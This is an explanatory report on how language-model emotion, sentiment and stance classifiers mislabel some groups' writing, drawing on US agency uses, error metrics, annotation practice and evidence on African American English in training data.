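# Bias and measurement error in language-model emotion and sentiment classification, and the unfair decisions they can cause

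## How emotion and sentiment labels reach institutional decisions

Affect classification means labeling a text with the emotion, sentiment or stance it expresses. The text may be a letter to a ministry, a staff survey answer, a complaint, or a telephone transcript. People used to do this work by reading, but software now does much of it. Increasingly, that software is a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of writing to predict which words come next. An institution with fifty thousand letters usually wants an overall result, such as the share of respondents who oppose a plan or whether customers are angrier than they were last year, and seldom needs the label on any one letter.

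All such labelling is sometimes wrong. If software mislabels one group's writing more often than another's, the totals misrepresent what that group feels or wants, and a decision based on them can disadvantage the group without anyone intending it.

### Sentiment, emotion and stance

Sentiment is whether a text is positive, negative or neutral in tone. Emotion is more specific: anger, fear, joy and so on. Stance is whether the writer supports or opposes a given proposal, whatever the tone. Suppose an agency proposes to limit what factories may discharge into rivers, and a resident writes:

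> Thirty years you let them poison this river. Shame on every one of you. Pass the rule.

The resident's comment is negative in sentiment, angry in emotion, and supportive in stance. An agency that counts negative comments as opposition will count this resident as an opponent, even though its software labelled the sentiment correctly. The mistake may also affect some people more than others, since those who have lived with a harm longest could well write most angrily in favour of ending it.

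### How software produces a label

The oldest method uses a dictionary, a list of words with scores that the software looks up and adds together. "Poison" and "shame" lower the river comment's total enough to make it negative. The method needs little computing power and gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't account for context, so "not bad" may score as bad.

Developers build a fine-tuned classifier by taking a language model that has already learned general patterns of writing and training it further on texts that people have labelled, often thousands of them. For each new text, the classifier produces a score for each label, perhaps 0.71 for anger, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the label applies. The classifier's quality depends heavily on its training examples, so one trained on film reviews is poorly suited to comments on river discharge.

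Staff using a prompted language model write an instruction in ordinary words, such as "Does this comment support the proposed rule, oppose it, or take no position?", and the model generates the answer. They need no labelled examples to start. The wording of the instruction largely replaces training examples in guiding how the model labels text, and changing the wording can change some of the labels.

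In an exploratory project, the US Department of Transportation tried methods closely related to all of these. Its code, *CAFE-public-comments*, sorts comments on fuel-economy standards by topic rather than sentiment, but the methods work the same way. The team tested eight conventional machine-learning algorithms, which are simpler than a fine-tuned language model but also trained on labelled examples. They checked the best one's output against a keyword list, with the option of having a person settle disagreements. They also tried several language models. In that version, the program prompted a model to return true or false for whether a comment was a legal one, and repeated the prompt if the model returned anything else. If the result was "true", the program stopped there. If it was "false", the program tried the next category, and it labelled the comment "unknown" if no category matched.

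The team chose this tiered procedure because other approaches had given inconsistent results. However, a comment that raises both a legal and an economic objection counts only as legal, because the legal question comes first. The team described the code as a prototype that did not represent the department's current way of processing comments.

### From text to decision

A model labels each text, the labels are totalled, and an institution uses the total to make a decision. Mistakes can enter before the model labels anything. If the texts it learned from (its training data) contain little writing in some dialect, or contain it mostly in hostile contexts, the model is likely to mislabel that dialect later. Mistakes can also come from the reference labels, which are the human judgments developers use to score a model's output. Readers disagree about what counts as angry, and some may hear anger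 more readily in one group's writing than in another's. A model with the same bias will agree with those readers, so the fault will not show in the test.

Whoever sets up the system chooses the prompt and the threshold. Lowering the threshold for anger from 0.7 to 0.5 will make the software flag more of the angry texts, but also more of the calm ones.

Before labels can be aggregated, somebody has to decide what to count. *AI for Processing Public Comments* (2026), a paper from the consultancy Cadmus, gives an example. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for comments on a proposed drinking-water rule for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It received about 122,200, of which about 120,500 were mass mailings that campaign groups had organised. If every submission counts once, the total reflects almost nothing but the template letters, whereas if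 every distinct text counts once, the remaining 1,700 or so comments dominate. Either method is defensible, depending on the question. Duplication also multiplies error, because software that mislabels one template will usually mislabel every copy.

The last step is interpretation, which is where the error with the river comment occurred. Officials can misread a correct total by mistaking tone for stance, or by treating the people who happened to write in as representative of the public.

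### Measuring the errors

Suppose 100 comments arrive and human readers judge 20 of them angry. A model labels the same 100.

| | Model: angry | Model: not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference label: angry** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Reference label: not angry** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR), often called recall, is the share of angry texts that the model labels angry. Here it is 16 of 20, or 80%. The model missed the other four angry texts, so its false negative rate is 20%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts without anger that the model labels angry, which here is 8 of 80, or 10%.

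Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct. Of the 24 texts it labelled angry, 16 were, so precision is 67%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.73. It is a popular headline figure, but it doesn't count the 72 texts that the model correctly did not label angry. Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence, the true share of texts that carry the label. If only 5 of the 100 texts had been angry, the same TPR and FPR would have given about 4 correct flags and 9 or 10 false ones, and precision would have dropped to around 30%.

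The table above does not separate the comments by who wrote them, so it can hide differences in error rates between groups. Suppose, with the same totals, that groups A and B each wrote 50 comments, 10 of them angry, and that the model finds 8 of the 10 in each group. Of the eight false alarms, two fall on group A and six on group B. The FPR is then 5% for A (2 of 40) and 15% for B (6 of 40). The agency's summary will show anger in 20% of A's comments, which is correct because the two misses and two false alarms cancel out. For B it will show 28%. An official would conclude that B is the angrier group, although the two are equally angry.

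This is differential error, meaning that the error rate depends on who wrote the text or on some other variable in the analysis. Random error, as the term is used here, affects everyone at the same rate. If both groups had had a false positive rate of 10%, the expected figure for each would have been 24%. Both figures would have been too high by the same amount, so the comparison between the groups would still have been correct. Collecting more comments reduces chance fluctuations but not a gap in error rates, so it may only make officials more confident in the wrong answer.

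The official in this example applied one model, one prompt and one threshold to everybody. When a neutral-looking practice like this disadvantages a protected group, the result is called disparate impact. Unequal treatment means that an institution handles people differently because of the group they belong to. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights raised a concern close to this at a July 2026 panel, covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. He worried that officials could tell an AI system to delete or ignore any comment that mentioned race or gender. An auditor might find that instruction by reading the prompt, but would not find group B's extra false alarms that way. What the law requires in either case depends on how the system is used.

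### Where institutions use such labels

US federal agencies are the easiest institutions to trace, because Congress requires them to publish an inventory of their AI uses. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the latest count in April 2026, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 3,611. Government Executive reports 105% growth over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. The difference seems to come mainly from the 2024 figure, which is 1,757 in Government Executive's count and roughly 2,100 as implied by the Brookings percentages.

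The inventory's 3,611 entries cover AI uses of every kind, from satellites to chatbots, so the total is little help in estimating how common affect classification is. Only 1,818 of them were in deployment or pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report some common uses collectively, including "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails". A mailroom tool that sorted citizens' messages by tone might therefore not have its own entry.

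#### Labels that feed policy totals

The clearest examples come from rulemaking, in which agencies invite public comment on proposed rules. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled at the July panel that contractors once photocopied the comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Bloomberg Environment, August 13) that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is using generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation, according to its AI use plans, is using agentic AI (software that carries out a series of steps on its own) to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Stance and sentiment can differ, so even if both tools worked perfectly, the CDC's would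 label the river comment as support and the Department of Transportation's would label it negative.

The CDC's project, *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, has a detailed entry in the 2024 inventory of HHS, the agency's parent department. Staff began in July 2023 with comments on an amendment to the foreign quarantine regulation. They used topic modelling, which groups texts by theme, and sentiment analysis, then turned to generative AI to capture stance. They had considered labelling comments by hand and training a classifier, but thought that a classifier trained on the arguments over one rule might not work for the next, whereas they could use a prompted model for any rule.

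That is a good reason in terms of labour but a weaker one in terms of accuracy, because a prompt that works for the quarantine rule may fail for another rule, and only new human labels would show it. The entry contains no error rate, overall or for any group. When asked whether there was documentation showing that the training and evaluation data were suitable, staff answered that it was missing or not available.

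In 2023 the Transportation Department's inventory listed a planned pilot in which the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration would use ChatGPT to analyse the sentiment of comments, judge their relevance, summarise them and find duplicates. The agency told FedScoop (*Pipeline safety agency's proposed pilot for ChatGPT in rulemaking raises questions*) that it did not plan to let generative AI influence its rulemaking. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that sentiment is not a relevant consideration under the law that governs rulemaking. On that view, an agency should answer the argument in each comment, and even a perfectly accurate count of angry commenters would be irrelevant.

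Other agencies have been less specific. The EPA has indicated that it may use AI to help read and respond to comments (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*). The UK government has built its own tools for sorting consultation responses.

Employers also aggregate sentiment across their staff. According to its own list of AI uses, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was using a language model as of March 2026 to summarise written answers to its annual staff survey, partly to identify "trends, patterns, and sentiments". If such a model misread the answers of some employees more than others, managers would get a false picture of who was unhappy and why.

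#### Labels that feed decisions about individuals

When a system labels individuals, an error affects one person directly and isn't averaged out across many. The most serious case in the federal inventory is probably a system that the Department of Veterans Affairs is developing for its crisis line. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, describe software that will listen to calls and draw on outside databases to assess the caller's mental state and risk of suicide. A false negative could leave a veteran in danger without urgent help. The stakes are much lower at GAO, which is exploring a help-desk assistant that would sort staff requests for IT support and whose listed techniques include sentiment analysis.

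As an employer, the US government has reportedly gone further than surveys. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an April 2025 Reuters report on the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team then under Elon Musk. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the team used AI to monitor at least one agency's communications for hostility to President Trump and his agenda. This is a use of stance detection, and a false positive could put an employee under suspicion for a sarcastic email.

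Commercial call centres and private employers also buy software that scores the tone of calls and messages, sometimes to rate the worker on the call. The federal inventory rules do not apply to them, so evidence about which software they use and how well it works is much harder to find.

A federal agency's duty to disclose testing of an AI tool depends on how the agency classifies the tool. OMB reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Agencies must answer questions about pre-deployment testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The 2025 inventory listed 445 high-impact uses, and Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some of the required information. HHS classifies just two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's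 *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

Critics think the test covers too little. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Office of Personnel Management interprets the test leniently in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, saying that AI output generally does not count as a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work.

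On that reading, a count of supporters and opponents will probably fall outside the category, because officials consider it alongside much other information. The CDC rated its stance tool as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting even under the broader 2024 test, which covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. Someone whom software wrongly flags may notice the consequences and complain, but a commenter wrongly counted as an opponent will ordinarily never learn of it. The error is therefore unlikely to be measured unless the agency does so itself.

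## Deciding what is measured and whose reading counts as correct

Every error rate in the previous section depended on the reference labels. The 20 angry comments counted as angry because human readers had judged them angry. Before anyone can measure how often a model is wrong, someone has to decide what the label means and whose judgment counts as correct.

Suppose a ministry proposes to stop the disability payment of anyone who misses two assessment appointments in a year. A claimant's daughter writes:

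> Wonderful idea, minister. Mum missed two appointments last year because she was in hospital. I'm sure she'll be thrilled to lose her money for it.

Suppose also that the daughter, if asked, would say she was mainly frightened when she wrote this. The correct label then depends on what the classifier is supposed to measure.

| What the label stands for | Correct label here | Who can supply it | Decisions it can support |
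|---|---|---|---|
| What the writer felt | Fear | The writer | Offering help to people who agree to be asked |
| What the text expresses | Scorn | A reader who knows the language and the context | Choosing the tone of a reply |
| What readers perceive | Anger for most, gratitude for a few | A sample of readers | Predicting how published comments will strike an audience |
| What the writer wants done | Opposes the proposal | The writer, or a reader with written rules | Reporting support and opposition |

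A sentiment dictionary would probably label the comment positive, and only readers who missed the sarcasm would agree. A ministry deciding whether to go ahead needs the information in the bottom row, which better detection of fear or scorn won't provide.

Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, treats detecting feelings and detecting opinions as separate tasks. Mohammad observes that users often have one task in mind and wrongly assume that an off-the-shelf system performs it. The word "sentiment" makes this mistake easy because people use it for both feelings and opinions. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, gave three language models 2,390 tweets about politicians that people had already labelled for support, opposition or no opinion. All three models matched those labels best when the prompt asked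 for stance, less well when it asked for "sentiment" without defining it, and worst when it asked for emotional tone. Burnham concluded that a researcher who measures opinion with a sentiment prompt should expect the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. Even newer, more capable models cannot tell from the word "sentiment" whether an official wants to know about feelings or opinions.

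A stance label also needs a stated target. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field. The tweet never mentions Donald Trump, yet a reader can infer that the writer is against him. Rewording the target can reverse the label, since a tweet in favour of legal abortion is against the "pro-life movement".

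### Testing whether an anger score measures discontent

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' long-standing vocabulary for this problem to the study of unfair software. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as discontent or need. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns it into a number. Construct validity is how well the number captures the construct, which Jacobs and Wallach stress is always a matter of degree.

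American software that selected patients for extra care was meant to find the people with the greatest needs, but its developers used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs for the same needs, so even accurate cost predictions would have understated their needs. Only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

Now suppose the ministry tracks public discontent with an anger score, the share of comments that a model labels angry. Jacobs and Wallach would begin with reliability, meaning whether the same input gives the same output at different times. Current models can do well on this test. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (2026), Jeong, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score 200 spoken diary entries from Korean call-centre workers five times each. The averaged anger scores reached a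 reliability of 0.995, where 1 means perfect repeatability. But a reliable measure can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads five kilos heavy every morning. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies this framework to language models used as judges, distinguishes random error, which harms reliability, from systematic error, which harms validity. An anger score that reads too high for one group has systematic error, and repeating the run will not reveal it.

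Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. Face validity requires only that the results look plausible, and an official can check it by reading the fifty comments with the highest anger scores. Content validity is harder to establish, because the ministry must first say whether "discontent" means disliking the proposal, distrusting the ministry or struggling to live on the payment. Anger covers only part of any of these. Some people who stand to lose their payment will write politely, some will sound resigned, and many will not write at all.

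Convergent validity is the degree to which a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. Jeong and colleagues compared the model's scores with those from a standard word-counting dictionary. The correlation was 0.65 for anger but only 0.08 for anxiety, so two tools can share a label and measure nearly unrelated things. Even the 0.65 should be read with caution, because the two measures were not fully independent. The dictionary did not work in Korean, so the team first had the same model translate the entries into English. Jacobs and Wallach add that agreement between two unvalidated measures can be falsely reassuring, because both may share a flaw. For the ministry, a direct survey of people's views on the proposal would be a better comparison than a second anger model.

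A score has discriminant validity if it doesn't pick up things it isn't meant to measure. If a discontent score varies with dialect, comment length or imperfect English among equally discontented people, it is partly measuring those things.

To test predictive validity and hypothesis validity, researchers check whether the score behaves as discontent should. For example, it should help predict formal complaints and be higher among people who would lose money than among those who would not. In Jeong and colleagues' data, workers' anger scores were higher on days when they reported more stress. This is some evidence that the scores measure strain at work, but it doesn't show that anger in a consultation measures opposition to a policy.

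The last aspect, consequential validity, covers what happens once people act on the numbers. Jacobs and Wallach describe how scoring teachers by their pupils' test results encouraged teaching to the test. If the ministry makes concessions where it measures the most anger, campaign groups will learn to write angrily, and people brought up to address officials politely will lose influence.

### Whether outward signs reveal emotion

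Psychologists disagree about whether anyone can infer a person's emotion from outward signs, and most of the argument has been about faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and found that people produce the expected expressions more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for an observer to diagnose the emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimated that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and added that they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that, of 13 emotion categories, the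 actors' faces showed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability.

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal that expressions carry meaning even if they don't match six basic emotions one to one. They wanted researchers to study the voice, head and body along with the face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a later analysis of 45,231 videos of people reacting, gives their view some support by identifying 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Both sides reject a fixed code in which a scowl means anger, but they still disagree about how much a richer set of signals could reveal about what a person feels.

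Text is somewhat better evidence of emotion than facial expressions, because people can say how they feel. In the ethics sheet, Mohammad finds little credible evidence linking facial expressions to inner states, but a substantial body of work linking language to them. Mohammad still maintains that no system can determine a person's true emotional state. At best, a system can capture what someone is trying to convey or what a reader perceives.

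Recent measurements suggest that language predicts self-reported emotion only modestly. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) collected 12,285 short recordings from 934 young American adults, who also reported how they felt at the time. Predictions for people the software had not seen before correlated with those reports at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. What people said was the strongest predictor. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation, which may be useful for research on large groups but is a weak basis for a claim about one person. The speakers had also been asked to describe their thoughts and feelings, which people in a consultation usually are not. The setting may matter a good deal. In *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, language correlated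 with self-reported emotion in a two-minute monologue but not in a 30-minute conversation.

Mohammad is more hopeful about trends across many texts than about individuals, because larger amounts of relevant data make inferences more reliable. More data does not, however, remove an error that falls mainly on one group. A ministry can therefore defend a claim like "readers would find 30% of these comments angry" if it has tested that claim on suitable readers. It has much weaker grounds for saying that 30% of the writers were angry.

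### Where reference labels come from

Writers are the natural authority on what they felt and what they want, and their labels can be cheap to collect. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, paid social media users $2.50 each to submit and label their own posts, and got 729 usable posts from 123 people, or about 42 cents a post. But writers can be hard to reach. An agency with a box of old letters can't ask the people who wrote them, and people who answer a follow-up question may differs from those who ignore it. People remembering an emotion also give too much weight to the most intense moment and the last one. These problems are smaller for stance, and an agency can often avoid them by putting a tick-box question on the consultation form.

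Outside annotators are strangers whom a researcher recruits, usually online, to read and label texts. Li and colleagues paid theirs $2.00 for a batch of five to ten posts, so each judgment cost 20 to 40 cents and six judgments on one post cost $1.20 to $2.40. Outside annotators are quick to find and can work on any archive. Mohammad points out that they supply perceived emotion. They also bring their own ideas of what politeness, joking and anger sound like.

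Annotators from the writers' community are more likely to know those conventions. A speaker of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, may hear affection in a phrase that another reader takes for a threat. Li and colleagues found that annotators who shared a writer's age group, gender and race came somewhat closer to the writer's own labels than other annotators. Recruiting matched annotators takes longer, and the team could not find enough Hispanic or non-binary participants on the platform it used. Demographic matching can also miss relevant experience. A reader of the daughter's age and race who has never dealt with the benefits office may not see why a missed appointment is frightening. A reader who has dealt with it may read their own experience into her comment.

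Expert coders cost the most per hour and usually follow written rules consistently, but their training affects what they notice. When Jeong and colleagues asked three clinicians which features of a diary entry mattered most for judging stress, the psychiatrist emphasised emotions such as anxiety, while the two clinical psychologists emphasised work and physical complaints.

An established questionnaire can also be a faulty reference. The same clinicians reviewed 42 cases in which a statistical model using the GPT-5.2 scores had disagreed with a standard stress questionnaire. Where the model had predicted high stress and the questionnaire had not shown it, 35 of the 66 causes they named were faults in the questionnaire. They could see the model's scores, which may have biased them in its favor. Where the questionnaire had shown high stress and the model had not predicted it, they blamed the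 model half the time.

### What agreement statistics can show

Researchers usually defend their reference labels by reporting how often the labellers agreed. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which can be misleadingly high when a label is rare. Suppose two readers each mark 10 of 100 comments as angry, and five of those comments are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so their agreement is 90%. But if each had marked 10 comments at random, their expected agreement would be 82%.

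Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It is often low for emotion labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit posts labelled for emotion, and 0.46 for a collection of hate speech.

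Kappa also has a weakness, since it can fall sharply when nearly all the labels are the same. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is less sensitive to this imbalance, and it is 0.88 for the two readers above. The choice of statistic can therefore change the conclusion. In another part of Jeong and colleagues' study, the three clinicians compared pairs of score profiles and preferred the language model's in 84% of decisions. Their agreement was 0.17 on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, and 0.73 on AC1. An agency should publish the full table of labels along with whichever statistic it prefers.

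An audit should also report which items it left out. Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight people label each tweet for stance, and average agreement with the majority was 73%. They then removed the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of labellers agreed, which raised average agreement to 82%. This is reasonable for building a clean research dataset. In an audit, though, the discarded comments might come mostly from one group, and the model would not be tested on the writing that is hardest to classify.

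High agreement doesn't establish that the labels are right. Three readers who have never heard an AAE expression may all mistake it for anger, giving a perfect kappa. Shared instructions can have the same effect. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit users' views on data centres, the two experts who wrote the rules for classifying stance also labelled the posts that served as ground truth. If their rules had treated every complaint about water use as opposition, the two would have agreed even where that was wrong. Using language models as the readers doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues found that five models generally agreed with one another more than people did but matched the writers' own labels poorly. Readers' labels have to be checked against a source outside the group, and for stance the obvious candidate is the writer.

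### Majority vote or recorded disagreement

When labellers disagree, most projects take the majority's answer. This gives each text one label, which makes scoring a model easier, and it filters out many careless answers. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), on the task of identifying unstated links between sentences, warns that labels can differ because someone misinterpreted the material, not only because two readings are valid. Mohammad adds that a project that keeps every label needs some way to handle racist or malicious ones and to tell them apart from rare but valid readings.

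Majority voting can produce wrong labels because the majority may be the people who understand least. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works, notes that voting can leave experts outnumbered and hide the views of minorities. Suppose the ministry receives 100 sarcastic comments like the daughter's, and five people read each one. Three of them always miss the sarcasm and label the comment as support. The other two have claimed benefits themselves and label it as opposition. A majority vote yields 100 supporters. Keeping the votes as proportions yields 60 supporters and 40 opponents, so the ministry can at least see that something is wrong. But all 100 writers were opponents, so averaging the readings also gives the wrong answer.

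Researchers who want to preserve differing readings call their approach perspectivism. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates a weak form, which considers several perspectives only during labelling, from a strong form, in which the model's output also reflects them. The strong form makes sense when the target is what readers perceive, because the spread of readings is what is being measured. When the target is stance, the writer usually has a position and could state it, so disagreement among readers suggests that some of them have missed something. The ministry should keep every label with a note of who gave it, check who disagrees with whom, and settle the case with someone who knows the writer's language and circumstances. A vote is reasonable if the disagreements show no pattern.

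### A specification for opposition to a benefit reform

The ministry can draw on published instructions for its rules. Mohammad and colleagues asked readers what they could infer about the writer's position, and told them that silence on the target did not mean neutrality. In the prompt from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), the first question is whether a text discusses the specific policy, and merely related topics do not count. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) uses a broader "neutral" label that covers unrelated, purely informational and ambiguous texts. The ministry should not copy that label, because if readers find one group's comments ambiguous more often, a single neutral label will make the group look indifferent.

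The specification could read as follows.

1. The ministry will use these labels to report how many commenters support or oppose the proposal, and to find objections that staff should read in full. It will not use them to assess any individual, or to estimate the views of people who did not comment.
2. The proposal is "to stop the disability payment of anyone who misses two assessment appointments in a year". Views on the minister, or on benefits in general, count only if they imply a position on this proposal.
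3. Readers answer one question: "Does the writer want this proposal to go ahead?" They ignore tone, and they read sarcasm for what the writer means.
4. "Supports" means that the writer wants the proposal to go ahead as written, even reluctantly. "Opposes" means that the writer rejects it and names no change that would make it acceptable. "Conditional" means that the writer would accept it with a stated change, such as an exemption for hospital stays. "No position" means that the comment takes no side or is about something else. "Unclear" means that the reader cannot tell, or finds two readings equally plausible.
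5. The online form asks writers the same question, with matching answers. A writer's own answer overrides any reader's label. Staff also put the question to a random sample of people who wrote by letter or email and agreed to further contact.
6. Three people read each comment in the test sample without seeing one another's labels. At least one has claimed a disability benefit. If the comment is in a dialect, at least two know that dialect well. None of them helped to write these rules.
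7. Staff keep every label, with the reader's relevant background. If the readers disagree, a fourth reader who knows the writer's dialect and the benefits system decides, and records the reason. Staff do not discard difficult comments.
8. Readers try the rules on 100 comments outside the test sample. Staff revise any rule that causes confusion, then fix the wording before the main labelling begins. The model receives the same rules and the same text as the readers.
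9. The ministry reports all five labels for each group of writers, and counts campaign templates separately from individually written comments. It does not add "unclear" to "no position", or describe either as consent.

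## Checking what the training data brings in

Once the ministry has decided what counts as opposition, it has to choose a model, and every available model has learned from text that someone else selected. That text can bias the model's labels in four ways. The pretraining corpus, the large collection of writing from which a language model first learns, may contain little from some groups. Developers' quality filters may have removed text written in some groups' dialects. The people who labelled the emotion examples may have misread some writers. The last stage of training, in which a model learns which answers people prefer, may favour standard language.

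All four are plausible, but that doesn't prove them. An experiment that changes only the data can show that the data cause an error. If a group is rare in the data and models also mislabel its writing, that is only a correlation.

### How little African American English the corpora contain

A language model learns what a phrase means from the words around it. In African American English (AAE), "be" before a verb can mark a habit, so a claimant who writes "they be losing my forms" is complaining that the office keeps losing them. The model can learn this sense from a corpus with thousands of ordinary conversations that use the construction. With very few examples, it has to rely on standard English, in which the sentence looks like a grammatical error, and it may label a serious grievance as a mild one. If most of the examples come from song lyrics, the model may associate the construction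 with the emotions in those lyrics.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 openly available corpora for AAE. It made up 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, and between 0.007% (RedPajama) and 0.18% (RedPajama-v2) in the other 11.

These figures are rough estimates from a classifier that measures how closely a text resembles tweets from largely Black neighbourhoods. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample of the documents it had flagged in C4, a widely used web corpus. They found AAE features in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50–60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was at least 90% confident. Many of the texts without AAE features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true shares could therefore be less than half the published ones, although the classifier will also have missed AAE inside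 documents written mostly in standard English.

Some of the text that looked like genuine AAE was also poor material. About 12% of the flagged C4 documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The native speakers thought 51% of the texts in which they found AAE features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and some came from companies' social media accounts.

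Deas and colleagues counted documents and did not test how the shortage affects a model's labels. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, came a little closer. They asked three models to write in AAE and compared the results with real interviews and tweets. Llama 3 8B used the habitual "be" 14% as often as people did. In the imitation interviews, one model used "ain't" three times as often as the real speakers, while another hardly used it. Dunlap and McCoy suspect the training data is the cause but did not test that explanation. A model that writes a dialect badly might also still read it adequately.

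There is also some evidence that plentiful training data on a group doesn't ensure that a model handles the group's emotions well. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 people who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that assert the self, such as pride, than to those that bind people together, such as friendly feelings. All six models did the reverse when playing a European American, even though that group is well represented in training data. The evidence is indirect, because the models were role-playing rather than labelling emotions.

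### Filters that remove a dialect

Before training begins, developers discard much of the text they download. The crudest filter is a block list, which drops any page containing a listed word. Developers use it to remove abuse, but it also removes pages where someone uses a listed word affectionately to a friend. Many newer filters are models that score each page for quality, language or toxicity. A quality filter trained on edited prose may give low scores to informal writing in a stigmatised dialect, whatever its content.

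C4 exists in two versions that differ only in whether the block list was applied, so comparing them shows the list's causal effect on the corpus. Deas and colleagues flagged 447,032 documents as AAE in the version without the list and 280,604 in the version with it. The list removed 37% of the flagged documents but less than 8% of all documents, cutting AAE's share from 0.11% to 0.07%. It also partly achieved its purpose, because the native speakers judged fewer of the remaining AAE texts to be inappropriate or stereotyped.

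The evidence on newer filters is weaker. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on equal numbers of AAE and standard English texts from RedPajama-v2, and 13 gave the AAE texts lower average scores. But the team chose AAE texts that its classifier had labeled with at least 80% confidence, and native speakers had found AAE features in fewer than a third of such texts in C4. Some of the texts the filters scored lower may therefore have been lists of rappers' names rather than AAE. The AAE texts were also about a third shorter on average, which could have affected their scores.

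Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real AAE conversation higher than AAE tweets and lyrics. So the filters don't simply reject the dialect, but few such transcripts are online for them to keep. As with the document counts, nobody in this study trained models on the filtered and unfiltered corpora to compare their emotion labels.

### Emotion labels supplied by outsiders

A fine-tuned classifier learns emotions from examples that people have labelled. Suppose the labellers come from outside a community and mistake its joking insults for anger. Their majority vote labels the insults as anger, and the classifier learns to label new jokes the same way. If the developers test it on other examples labelled by the same people, it will score well because the test contains the same mistake.

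*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of emotion labels. It contains 58,009 English comments from Reddit, which 82 raters labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral". The raters were all native English speakers from India, and they saw neither the author's name nor the forum where the comment had appeared. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

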